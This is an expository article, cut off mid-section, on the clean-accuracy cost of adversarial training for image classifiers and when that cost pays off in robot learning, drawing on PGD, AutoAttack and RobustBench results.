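# The robustness-accuracy tradeoff in adversarial training, and whether it pays in robot learning

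## How adversarial training works and how its effects are measured

Adversarial training trains a neural network on inputs altered on purpose to make it fail. The network then withstands such alterations better, but it often makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs. A robot's sensors deliver ordinary inputs nearly all the time, so the practical question is when the added robustness is worth a possible loss in everyday performance.

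Researchers debate whether adversarial training reduces performance on ordinary inputs and, if it does, whether the loss is unavoidable or only a flaw in current methods. They also debate whether the protection is worth any loss. On the last question, Lechner, Hasani and colleagues concluded in 2021 that adversarial training was "not ready for robot learning".

### Adversarial examples

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) made an image classifier, GoogLeNet, label a photograph of a panda as a gibbon by adding a faint pattern to it. The pattern changed each colour value by 0.007 on the network's input scale, about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. A person sees no difference between the two pictures. Later surveys, such as *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), reproduce the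 example.

The altered photograph is an adversarial example, an input that an attacker has designed to make a network give a wrong answer. Most research also requires the alteration to be small, so that the right answer stays the same and nobody has to label the new image by hand. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) calls work on small pixel changes a tool for basic research but does not consider it a good model of real attacks, in which an opponent can present any input. This matters for robots because they are more likely to encounter glare, an unfamiliar object or a shove than a computed pattern of pixel changes.

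### The two training objectives

In standard training, engineers choose the network's weights to minimise its average error on unaltered training data. Textbooks call this empirical risk minimisation. With $n$ training examples the objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big).$$

Here $x_i$ is the $i$-th training input, such as a camera image represented as a list of pixel values, and $y_i$ is its correct answer, such as "panda" or a steering angle. The network is $f_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for all of its adjustable weights. The loss $L$ is a number that grows as the network's output moves away from the correct answer.

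Adversarial training places a second optimisation inside the first:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\big).$$

Here $\delta_i$ is the alteration added to input $i$, and $\|\delta_i\|_\infty$ is the largest change it makes to any pixel value. The condition under the "max" limits this change to at most $\varepsilon$, the attack budget. The perturbation set contains every alteration that meets this condition. *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* (Lechner, Amini and colleagues, 2022) uses both objectives in this form and states $\varepsilon$ on the 0–255 pixel scale, where a budget of 8 is about 3% of the range. Papers that rescale pixel values to 0–1 write the same budget as 8/255, or 0.031.

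The attacker solves the inner maximisation, and the trainer solves the outer minimisation. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) showed that this formula covers most earlier attacks and defences, and traced it back to Abraham Wald's work on statistical decisions around 1940. The formula is attractive because a very small value would amount to a guarantee that the loss is small for every allowed alteration. That guarantee covers only alterations in the perturbation set, so a network trained against pixel changes of up to 8 has no guarantee for changes of 20 or for the change in lighting at dusk.

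### Computing the worst alteration

Nobody can solve the inner maximisation exactly for a network of realistic size, so trainers approximate it. The cheapest method is the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in the panda paper. The trainer runs an image through the network, computes the loss, and then works backwards through the layers to obtain the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. This gradient has one entry for each pixel value, and the sign of the entry shows whether raising that value would raise or lower the loss. The method ignores the size of the entries and moves every pixel value by the full budget in the harmful direction:

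$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x),y)\big).$$

The survey *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes a last step that clips the result to valid pixel values, 0 to 255 for an ordinary image. If the loss were linear in the pixel values, this single-step attack would find the exact worst case. But the loss of a real network isn't linear, so the worst direction at the original image may no longer be the worst a short distance away.

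Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with the bending by taking several smaller steps and recomputing the gradient after each one:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x^{t}),y)\big)\Big).$$

The superscript $t$ counts the steps and $\alpha$ is the step size. The projection $\Pi$ takes any pixel value that has strayed more than $\varepsilon$ from the original and puts it back at the limit. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues trained with a budget of 8 and seven steps of size 2. One round of their training runs as follows:

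1. Draw a batch of training images and add a random change within the budget to each.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and move every pixel value by 2 in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Put back any value that now differs from the original by more than 8.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the images have taken seven steps.
5. Compute the loss on the altered images with their original labels, and adjust the weights $\theta$ to lower it.

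The weights change in every round, so the trainer has to compute new alterations each time. With seven attack steps, each weight update takes about eight forward-backward passes through the network, compared with one in standard training. Lechner and colleagues say this extra computation is why training commonly uses faster attacks, either the one-step method or an iterated version that takes $k$ steps of size $\varepsilon/k$.

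Training on one-step attacks takes less computation than training on PGD, but it can fail to make a network robust. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on one-step attacks with a large perturbation budget fitted the narrow set of adversarial examples that the attack produces. Those networks did poorly on natural images and had no resistance to PGD.

### A linear classifier worked by hand

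A linear classifier is a simple example of why tiny input changes do so much damage. It multiplies each value in the input $x$ by the corresponding weight in $w$, adds the products and a constant $b$, and outputs +1 if the total is positive and −1 if it is negative. The margin, $y(w\cdot x+b)$, is this total multiplied by the correct label $y$, so a positive margin means the output is correct.

Take three inputs $x = (0.5,\ 0.4,\ 0.2)$, weights $w = (3,\ -2,\ 1)$, $b = -0.45$ and a correct label of +1. The margin is 1.5 − 0.8 + 0.2 − 0.45 = 0.45, and the classifier is right. Now let an attacker change each input by at most 0.1. The most harmful choice lowers the inputs with positive weights and raises the input with a negative weight, which gives (0.4, 0.5, 0.1). The new margin is 1.2 − 1.0 + 0.1 − 0.45 = −0.15, and the classifier is wrong. The margin has dropped by 0.6, which is the budget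 of 0.1 times the sum of the absolute weights, 3 + 2 + 1 = 6. The rule holds for any linear classifier:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} y\big(w\cdot(x+\delta)+b\big) = y(w\cdot x+b) - \varepsilon\sum_j |w_j|.$$

Random changes of the same size are far less harmful. Of the eight ways to move each of the three inputs up or down by 0.1, only the one above flips the answer, and the average effect over all eight is zero. The gap widens with the number of inputs. A colour image of 160 by 48 pixels holds 23,040 values. If every weight has a magnitude of 0.01 and each value can change by up to 8/255, the worst alteration shifts the total by about 7.2. Randomly moving each value up or down by 8/255 typically shifts the total by only about 0.05, because most of the changes cancel out.

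Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of unaltered digits and 99% of digits altered by the gradient-sign method, which could change each pixel by up to a quarter of the pixel range. They also tested whether adding random noise to the training data would protect a deeper network that classified all ten digits. On attacked digits, that type of network had an error rate of 89.4% after standard training, 86.2% and 90.4% after training with two kinds of random noise, and 17.9% after adversarial training. Adversarial training also slightly reduced the error on unaltered digits, from 0.94% to 0.84%, so the method does not always reduce ordinary accuracy. However, classifying handwritten digits is an easy task, and the attack used only one step.

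### Clean and robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the percentage of unaltered test inputs that a trained classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the percentage it still labels correctly under a stated attack and budget. Ideally, robust accuracy would count only inputs for which no allowed alteration causes an error. Lechner and colleagues point out that checking this for even one input is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it in reasonable time for networks of the usual size. Certified training avoids this problem by bounding the network's worst output during training, but most studies run an attack and count the inputs that are still labeled correctly. A better attack might cause more errors, so the measured figure is an upper limit on the true robust accuracy.

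One CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues has a clean accuracy of 87.3%. At a budget of 8, the same network's robust accuracy is 56.1% under the one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty, so measured robustness depends on the attack used.

Robust accuracy depends just as much on the attacker's budget. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, measured the robust accuracy of JEM-10, a CIFAR-10 defence, at 48.0% with a budget of 4 and 9.9% with a budget of 8. An attacker with a budget of half the pixel range can turn any photograph into a uniform grey square, so no classifier can do better than guess.

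Croce and Hein built AutoAttack because researchers kept publishing defences that later attacks broke. It combines two versions of PGD that adjust the step size automatically, an attack that searches for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, and a random search that needs no gradient. A network is counted as failing on an input if any of the four attacks succeeds. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers for 48 of 49 published networks, and the gap exceeded 10 percentage points for 13. The robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network fell only from 47.0% to 44.0%, while that of another defence fell from 31.4% to zero.

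Weak attacks can fail for reasons unrelated to the network's robustness. PGD follows the gradient of the loss. When a network assigns a probability of almost exactly 1 to the correct class, the gradient of the usual loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and the attack stays where it started. Croce and Hein demonstrated this on one defence by dividing the network's raw outputs by a constant, which doesn't change any of its decisions. This restored the gradients, and the measured robust accuracy fell sharply.

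A fair comparison also needs the clean accuracy of a network with standard training. Bunzel (2026) observes in *VanillaBench* that papers on robust networks seldom report this figure, and finds that robust networks' clean accuracy is on average 7.7 to 29.5 percentage points below that of the best standard networks, depending on the benchmark. The usual perturbation budgets in these benchmarks are 8 for small CIFAR images and 4 for larger ImageNet photographs.

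With all the figures in hand, a simple calculation shows when the exchange pays. Suppose adversarial training costs $c$ points of clean accuracy and gains $g$ points of robust accuracy, and attackers alter a share $q$ of the inputs. The adversarially trained network makes fewer mistakes overall if

$$q > \frac{c}{c+g}.$$

For example, a loss of 2 points and a gain of 26 give a break-even share of 2/28, or about 7%. In a 2018 lecture, Goodfellow calculated a share of 7.1% for adversarial logit pairing, a defence for ImageNet classifiers. His calculation assumes that all errors are equally bad and that attackers target both networks equally often. He also warned that a smarter attack could change the result.

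It did so within weeks. Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, ran PGD for up to 1,000 steps, where the defence's own test code used 20, and measured a robust accuracy of 0.6% against a published 27.9%. The developers of the defence replied that their published figure came from other networks, which they had not released, so the two numbers are not strictly comparable. But if the gain in the example above shrinks from 26 points to 1, the break-even share rises from 7% to 67%, and few robots are attacked that often.

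### From test images to a moving robot

These percentages are measured on independent test data, where each example is drawn separately from one distribution and an error on one image doesn't affect the next. Goodfellow notes that attackers break this independence, because someone who finds a single image that fools a network can send it repeatedly. A robot breaks it even without an attacker, because it operates in closed loop, meaning that its actions change what it senses next. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) identifies this as a reason why machines trained to copy an expert often perform badly. For example, a car that steers slightly wrong ends up slightly off its line, where its camera may capture a view that the expert's recordings don't contain, and its next error is likely to be larger.

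The loop can also correct errors. A steering network that processes ten images a second and errs on 1% of them makes one error every ten seconds on average. If the errors are randomly to the left or right, the car wobbles and recovers, but if they all occur at the same bend, it leaves the road on every lap.

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, measured how well ordinary tests on recorded images predict driving performance. They trained 45 steering networks and tested each on recorded images and then in the CARLA simulator. In a town absent from the training data, the correlation between average squared steering error and the share of completed trips was only 0.39 in absolute value, even among the better half of the networks. Of two networks with similar prediction error, one crashed in every trial, typically by mistiming a turn,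 and the other completed most of its trips. When the recorded test images included views from cameras angled to the sides, the correlation rose to 0.77, which fits the idea that ordinary test sets leave out recovery from small errors.

*Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) later found an even weaker link when it compared 82 driving models on longer routes with traffic. In the earlier study, the two error measures that worked best on images from a single forward camera had correlations of about 0.65. In the later one, they had correlations of 0.22 and 0.56 with a score that combines distance covered with penalties for collisions and other infractions. The researchers had deliberately degraded some of the models to widen the range of ability, so the exact values may not apply to networks that a company would deploy. Neither study involved adversarial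 training, but their results make it unsafe to infer a number of crashes from a change in accuracy.

Some tasks have a rough threshold instead. Lechner and colleagues report that, in experiments on a physical robot, acceptable behaviour seemed to need an accuracy above 90% for recognising hand gestures and above 80% for steering by lidar, a laser range sensor. On the gesture task, a five-point drop in accuracy would therefore leave the robot usable if it started from 97% but not if it started from 92%.

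## Image classifiers on CIFAR and ImageNet: how much accuracy is lost

Published estimates of the clean accuracy lost to adversarial training range from less than one percentage point to about thirty. The estimates vary partly because studies use different datasets and attack budgets, and much of the remaining variation depends on which standard network researchers use for comparison.

### Early measurements

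Adversarial training lowered the clean accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' 2017 CIFAR-10 network by about 8 points, from 95.2% to 87.3%. A narrower network lost more, falling from 92.7% to 79.4%, an early sign that larger networks lose less accuracy when trained for robustness.

*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) compared 18 ImageNet classifiers and found that the more accurate ones could generally be fooled by smaller changes to an image. All 18 had standard training, so the study compares architectures and doesn't measure how much accuracy is lost through adversarial training.

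TRADES, which won the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge, made the tradeoff adjustable. It adds a penalty to the ordinary loss when an adversarial alteration changes the network's output, and the engineer sets the weight of that penalty. On CIFAR-10, its developers reported a clean accuracy of about 89% with a light penalty and 85% with a heavier one, at a time when standard networks had reached 96%. In *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, Hou and Liu (2026) measured the effect of the weight on a smaller network. Reducing it to a tenth raised clean accuracy from 81.9% to 91.5% but lowered robust accuracy from 41.5% to 3.3%.

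### The gap across 186 networks

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues) runs AutoAttack on robust networks from many research groups and ranks them on a public leaderboard. It accepts only networks that have usable gradients, always give the same output for the same input and do not run an optimisation while classifying. These rules exclude defences that mainly make gradient attacks harder to run. RobustBench also invites outside researchers to submit stronger attacks, so a network's score can fall after publication.

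To measure how much accuracy is lost in exchange for this robustness, Bunzel compared the clean accuracy of 186 of the listed networks, published from 2018 to 2024, with that of standard networks. The robust networks fall into four tracks. Three use the usual pixel budgets, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and ImageNet (1,000 classes).

The fourth track also uses CIFAR-10 but limits the Euclidean length of the change to the whole image, $\|\delta\|_2$, to 0.5 on a 0–1 pixel scale. A CIFAR image has 3,072 values, so an attacker who spreads the change evenly can shift each value by only $0.5/\sqrt{3072}$, or about 2.3 on the 0–255 scale. The attacker can also concentrate the change on a few pixels.

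The table gives the mean accuracies and the mean gaps in percentage points.

| Track | Robust networks | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Below best standard network | Below median standard network | Below same or similar architecture | Below same architecture only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, budget 8 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 12.0 | 11.4 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 7.7 | 7.1 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
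| CIFAR-100, budget 8 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 29.5 | 24.3 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, budget 4 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 17.9 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

On ImageNet, the 17.9-point gap shrinks by nearly half when the robust network is compared with the median standard network instead of the best one. The best one, CoCa, reaches 91.0% clean accuracy after pretraining on billions of images from other sources. Only one of the 30 robust ImageNet networks used extra data. The 17.9-point gap therefore includes both the accuracy lost to adversarial training and the accuracy gained from a larger model and far more data.

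Bunzel tried to separate these effects by also computing reference accuracies that exclude models trained with extra data. This fails for the best accuracy, which is the same with and without the filter on every dataset and still comes from CoCa on ImageNet. The filter relies on labels from the website Papers with Code, and Bunzel acknowledges that these labels may be unreliable.

Comparing networks with the same architecture comes closer to showing engineers what adversarial training would do to the network they have chosen. Only 90 of the robust networks have an exact match, and two have no match. For the other 94, Bunzel used a related architecture as a proxy. For example, nobody had published a standard accuracy for WideResNet-70-16, a popular choice in robustness research (the numbers give depth and width, in that order). Its proxy is the smaller WideResNet-40-8, which has 95.34% accuracy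 on CIFAR-10.

This proxy seems to have caused an error in the CIFAR-100 results. A robust WideResNet-70-16 with 75.13% clean accuracy is listed as 20.21 points below its match, which implies a standard accuracy of 95.34%. That is the proxy's accuracy on CIFAR-10, a much easier dataset. The standard WideResNet-28-10 reaches 80.75% on CIFAR-100, which would make the gap 5.6 points. The mean of 17.5 points is therefore too high, and the 14.0 points from exact matches is the safer figure, although it comes from only ten networks.

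The proxies also affect the few cases in which a robust network seems to beat its baseline. Bunzel counts two, with leads of 0.40 points on the Euclidean CIFAR-10 track and 0.39 on ImageNet. The same paper reports a third elsewhere, with a lead of 0.17 points on the Euclidean track. Both CIFAR-10 leads are over a smaller proxy, WideResNet-40-8, and the leaderboard shows that the network with the larger lead also trained on extra images. On that track, every robust network with an exactly matched baseline trails it by at least 0.84 points.

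The gap in clean accuracy between robust and standard networks has narrowed on ImageNet. The mean for newly published robust networks rose from 62.6% in 2019 to 77.4% in 2024, while the best standard accuracy rose from 87.5% to 91.0%, so the gap fell from about 25 points to under 14. The trend on CIFAR-10 is less clear because the leaderboard behind the yearly figures has lost some of its older entries, which makes the early gap look too small. Bunzel lists 93.57% as the best standard accuracy available in 2018, but uses 96.0%, from a 2016 paper, in another comparison.

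Some figure captions in the paper also contradict its tables. One caption says every CIFAR-10 network has clean accuracy below 64%, while the tables give a mean of 87.5%. The numbers quoted here come from the tables and the main text.

### The current leaders

In VanillaBench, the most robust CIFAR-10 network is a WideResNet-94-16 with 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy. It uses MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations in a network's internal signals after adversarial training. The network's clean accuracy is 5.9 points below that of the best standard network.

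The same network has a lower robust accuracy, 73.10%, in the May 2026 tables of Croce and colleagues. MeanSparse networks led all four tracks in VanillaBench, and their scores are now 2.2 to 3.2 points lower on all four. The tables include no explanation, but the most likely one is a stronger attack, because clean accuracy did not change.

Another WideResNet-94-16, from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), now ranks first on CIFAR-10, with 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy. The leader on the Euclidean track has 95.54% and 84.97%, and the leader on CIFAR-100 has 75.22% and 42.66%. On ImageNet, the top network has 78.62% and 59.68%. It leads by only 0.12 points of robust accuracy, or six images in a test of 5,000, and the runner-up has higher clean accuracy. None of the listed networks is newer than 2024.

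### One network at several attack budgets

RobustBench fixes one budget per track, so it can't show how the accuracy loss grows with the budget. Hou and Liu measured this by training the same architecture, WideResNet-28-10, at five budgets. They also used Tiny-ImageNet, a 200-class reduced version of ImageNet. The attack in this table is 20-step PGD, which is weaker than AutoAttack.

| Training budget | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attack budget 2 | CIFAR-10, attack budget 8 | CIFAR-100, clean | Tiny-ImageNet, clean |
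|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard) | 95.4% | 5.4% | 0.0% | 78.4% | 69.8% |
| 1 | 94.7% | 78.7% | 14.1% | 74.5% | 69.1% |
| 2 | 93.2% | 81.9% | 28.3% | 71.4% | 67.5% |
| 4 | 90.9% | 81.9% | 39.8% | 67.2% | 64.4% |
| 8 | 86.4% | 78.1% | 45.1% | 60.2% | 59.8% |

Adversarial training with a perturbation budget of 8 lowers the network's clean accuracy by 9 points on CIFAR-10, 10 on Tiny-ImageNet and 18 on CIFAR-100. With a budget of 1, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls by just 0.7 points, while accuracy against attacks of size 2 rises from 5.4% to 78.7%. Training with a budget of 8 protects slightly less well against these attacks and lowers clean accuracy almost thirteen times as much.

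According to the break-even formula from the previous section, training at a budget of 1 reduces total errors against an attacker with a budget of 2 if attackers alter more than about 1% of the inputs. Training at 8 reduces them only above 11%. Copying the usual benchmark budget would therefore be a mistake for a team that expects small disturbances. However, the network trained at 1 classifies only 14.1% of images correctly when the attack has size 8.

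Other training objectives don't seem to avoid this tradeoff. Hou and Liu cite work from 2020 in which plain adversarial training matched the balance between accuracy and robustness that TRADES and a similar method achieve, just by changing the training budget.

### What has narrowed the gap

Additional training images have helped more than any other change. The leaderboard of Croce and colleagues has several entries for WideResNet-70-16 on CIFAR-10, all tested at a budget of 8, that differ mainly in their training data:

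| Training data | Year | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 only | 2020 | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| CIFAR-10 and extra real images | 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| CIFAR-10 and generated images | 2021 | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| CIFAR-10 and images from a better generator | 2023 | 93.25% | 70.69% |

The first two networks come from the same paper, and the second has higher clean and robust accuracy. The generated images in the last two rows come from diffusion models, which learn to produce new images that resemble the training set. The training recipes also changed between papers, so the data may not explain all of the gains. Standard networks can use more data too, so a fair estimate of the accuracy lost to adversarial training would require training both networks on the same images. Bunzel raises this question but doesn't settle it.

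Larger networks help most when there are enough training images. Croce and colleagues list two networks from the same 2020 paper that performed about equally without extra data. WideResNet-34-20 reached 85.6% clean accuracy and 56.8% robust accuracy, while the much deeper WideResNet-70-16 reached 85.3% and 57.1%. With generated images from the 2023 work, moving from WideResNet-28-10 to WideResNet-70-16 raised clean accuracy from 92.4% to 93.3% and robust accuracy from 67.3% to 70.7%.

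Bartoldson and colleagues studied how robustness grows with network size, the amount of data and the quality of the generated images. Their fitted curves level off at a robust accuracy of about 90%, and they concluded that reaching this level by scaling alone would be impractical. People who labelled the attacked images also reached about 90%, because some changes within a budget of 8 make a tiny CIFAR image look like something else. A classifier's answer on those images may be reasonable even when it counts as an error.

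MixedNUTS, which Bai, Zhou and colleagues published in 2024, instead combines the class probabilities of a standard network and a robust one, without retraining either. A robust network tends to be more confident when it is right than when it is wrong, even under attack. MixedNUTS exaggerates that difference by rescaling the robust network's outputs, so the robust network dominates the combined prediction when it is confident and the standard network has more influence otherwise.

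On CIFAR-100, Croce and colleagues list MixedNUTS at 83.08% clean and 41.80% robust accuracy. The leading single network has 75.22% and 42.66%, so the mixture gains almost 8 points of clean accuracy and loses less than one point of robustness. It gains less clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 (about 2 points) and ImageNet (about 3), again losing about one point of robustness. The mixture also needs more computation because two large networks have to process every image, which may be feasible on a server but not on a robot's onboard computer.

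Better training recipes have achieved much less when the architecture and the data stay the same. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) compared methods from 2018 to 2025 on PreActResNet-18, a small network. Plain adversarial training with a 2018 technique that averages the network's weights during training gave 83.50% clean and 49.89% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Their new method gave 82.76% and 51.65%, raising the average of the two accuracies by only half a point. By contrast, the RobustBench tables list the same architecture at 87.35% and 58.50% after training on generated images.

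Wang and colleagues define images near a decision boundary as those an attacker can get misclassified with a tenth of the usual budget. They found that altering these images less during training barely changed the network's robustness but could improve clean accuracy, so their new method uses weaker attacks on them. It also trains the network so that its output for a blend of two altered images matches the same blend of its outputs for the unaltered versions. On WideResNet-28-10, the basic version raised clean accuracy from 87.49% to 87.54% and AutoAttack accuracy from 50.96% to 51.76%. In October, *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) still described the tradeoff as hard to handle.

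Hou and Liu report a much larger improvement with a network that takes the expected attack budget as a second input. A small added module uses this number to rescale the network's internal signals. On CIFAR-10, their WideResNet-28-10 reaches 94.56% accuracy on clean images with the budget input set to 0, and 46.63% under attack with it set to 8. Each figure is close to or above that of a network trained only for that budget.

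In operation, though, a robot does not know whether someone has altered the current image. A smaller version of the network, ResNet-18, classified only 11.7% of images correctly when the researchers set its budget input to 0 and attacked with a budget of 8. With the input fixed at 8, its clean accuracy was 87.4%, compared with 84.1% for ordinary adversarial training and 95.1% for standard training. So without knowledge of the attack, the method recovers about 3 of the 11 lost points. On Tiny-ImageNet, the larger network's accuracy at an attack budget of 8 was only 21.8%, compared with 39.6% for a network trained at that budget. Hou and Liu leave detecting the attack level to future work.

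### Adversarial examples that raise clean accuracy

Goodfellow and colleagues saw a small gain in clean accuracy on handwritten digits. In *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020) also improved clean accuracy on ImageNet, using a method called AdvProp. They trained a network on original and altered images together, but gave it a separate set of normalisation layers for each kind. These layers keep the network's internal signals in a steady range, and the two kinds of image produce signals with different averages and spreads. For testing, they kept only the set for original images.

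AdvProp raised the clean accuracy of the classifier EfficientNet-B7 on ImageNet by 0.7 points and reduced its errors on corrupted photographs. The method was designed to improve recognition of ordinary images, and it used altered images as a demanding kind of data augmentation. It doesn't show that a network can withstand strong attacks without losing clean accuracy, since the networks on RobustBench have to classify altered and unaltered images with the same layers.

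### New images, bad weather and human judgement

Clean accuracy is usually measured on test images that resemble the training images. A robot also faces distribution shift, a natural difference between training and operating conditions, such as a change in season or lighting. If adversarial training helped with such shifts, that might make up for some of the lost clean accuracy.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *OODRobustBench*, tested 706 robust networks on newly collected test sets, on corrupted images and against kinds of attack absent from training. Robust accuracy fell severely. Networks that were more robust on the original test set generally remained more robust on the new data. The standard benchmark is therefore still useful for ranking networks, but it overstates their robust accuracy under new conditions.

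Adversarial training gives mixed results in tests without an attacker. CIFAR-10-C is a version of the CIFAR-10 test set with added noise, blur, fog and other corruptions. Croce and colleagues report that a standard WideResNet-28-10 gets 73.5% of these images right, and a larger network with adversarial training and extra data gets 82.8%. But a network trained with AugMix, which blends several random alterations of each image, gets 89.1%, and its clean accuracy is also higher than the adversarially trained network's, at 95.8% against 92.2%. Random data augmentation therefore gives more protection against corruptions of this kind, with less loss of clean accuracy.

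The average also hides large differences between corruptions. One example is fog, which outdoor robots regularly meet. Croce and colleagues tested networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with the heaviest level of fog. The standard network classified 74.4% correctly, while the three adversarially trained ones classified between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly.

Adversarial training also compares poorly on ImageNet-C, a set of corrupted ImageNet photographs. A standard ResNet-50 classifies 76.7% of clean images and 39.5% of corrupted images correctly. An adversarially trained WideResNet-50-2, a larger network, gets 68.6% and 36.1%. A ResNet-50 trained with AugMix gets 77.3% and 49.3%.

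Adversarial training and AugMix can work together. For one small CIFAR-10 network, adding a form of adversarial training to AugMix raised accuracy on corrupted images from 86.6% to 88.5% and lowered clean accuracy by only 0.2 points. The choice of alterations seems to matter, because this form of training limits how different an altered image looks rather than how much each pixel value changes.

Another possible benefit is that robust networks might rely on the same image features as people, which could make their remaining errors easier to anticipate. Some evidence for this comes from earlier experiments on small images, in which researchers generated pictures that a standard and a robust network labelled differently. People tended to agree with the robust network.

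In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) applied a harder test to four of the most robust ImageNet classifiers. They searched the outputs of an image generator for pictures that two of the classifiers confidently assigned to different classes, such as a lion and a race car. The search produced 1,008 pictures, and 60 people chose between the two labels. Each classifier agreed with a person's choice 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, no better than chance. The majority vote of other people predicted the same choices 85.0% to 86.8% of the time.

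The design explains part of this result. The two classifiers always disagree, so exactly one of them matches any given answer, and their average agreement has to be 50%. The experiment could have found a classifier that agreed with people more often than its rivals, but it found none. The 17 other robust networks that Reznik and colleagues tested are better evidence, because they were not used to create the pictures. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. These networks were all adversarially trained, so the 14-point difference can't show whether that training moved them closer to human judgement or further from it.

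## A constructed classification problem, and four explanations of the loss

Adversarial training usually lowers the clean accuracy of image classifiers, but measurements alone can't show whether the loss is unavoidable. Researchers have traced it to four causes: useful features that small changes to an image can destroy, flaws in the training methods, too few training examples, and networks that are too small. Engineers can address the last three with better methods, more examples and larger networks, but they can't remove the first because it is a property of the data.

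### A problem in which accuracy and robustness conflict

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a classification problem in which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. Each input has a label of +1 or −1, with equal probability. One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time and has the opposite sign otherwise. The other $d$ features are weak. Each is drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1 and a mean of $\eta$ for inputs labelled +1 and $-\eta$ for inputs labelled −1.

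With $d$ = 10,000 weak features and $\eta = 3/\sqrt{d} = 0.03$, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time. Averaging all 10,000 cancels most of the noise and leaves a standard deviation of only 0.01. The average has a mean of 0.03 on the correct side of zero, which is three standard deviations away, so its sign is right 99.87% of the time. A classifier that averages the weak features is therefore almost five percentage points more accurate than one that uses only the strong feature.

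An attacker who can change every feature by up to $2\eta$, or 0.06, can move the mean of the average from 0.03 to −0.03. The averaging classifier is then right only 0.13% of the time. The strong feature is either +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 can't flip its sign, and a classifier that uses only this feature keeps its accuracy of 95%.

Combining the two kinds of feature doesn't avoid the conflict. Let $p$ be the reliability of the strong feature, here 0.95. Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with a clean accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ satisfies

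$$\text{robust accuracy} \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta .$$

With $p$ = 0.95, robust accuracy is at most $19\delta$. A classifier with 96% clean accuracy can therefore have at most 76% robust accuracy, and one with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19%.

The proof tracks how the attack changes the weak features. On unaltered inputs, the weak features come from the distribution of the correct class, and the strong feature agrees with that class with probability $p$. Let $a$ be the classifier's error rate when the strong feature agrees and $b$ the rate when it disagrees. The classifier's clean error is then $\delta = pa + (1-p)b$.

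The attack makes the weak features look exactly like those of the wrong class. In a share $p$ of cases the strong feature is still right, and the classifier answers correctly only if it follows the strong feature over the weak ones. It does so at the rate $b$, because the same choice is an error on clean inputs. In the remaining cases all the features point to the wrong class, and the classifier is right only at the rate $a$. Its robust accuracy is therefore $pb + (1-p)a$. For a given clean error $\delta$, this is largest when $a$ is zero and $b$ is $\delta/(1-p)$, which gives the limit above. For example, a classifier that errs on 1% of clean inputs can make all its errors in the 5% of cases where the features disagree. It then follows the strong feature in 20% of those cases, and its robust accuracy is 0.95 × 20%, or 19%.

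The argument applies to any type of classifier, even with unlimited training data. But it proves only that such problems exist, not that photographs or a robot's camera images resemble the constructed one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, likewise states the general result only as a fact about some distributions.

### Clean error and boundary error

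The TRADES training method starts from a way of splitting a classifier's errors under attack. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, write

$$\text{robust error} = \text{clean error} + \text{boundary error}.$$

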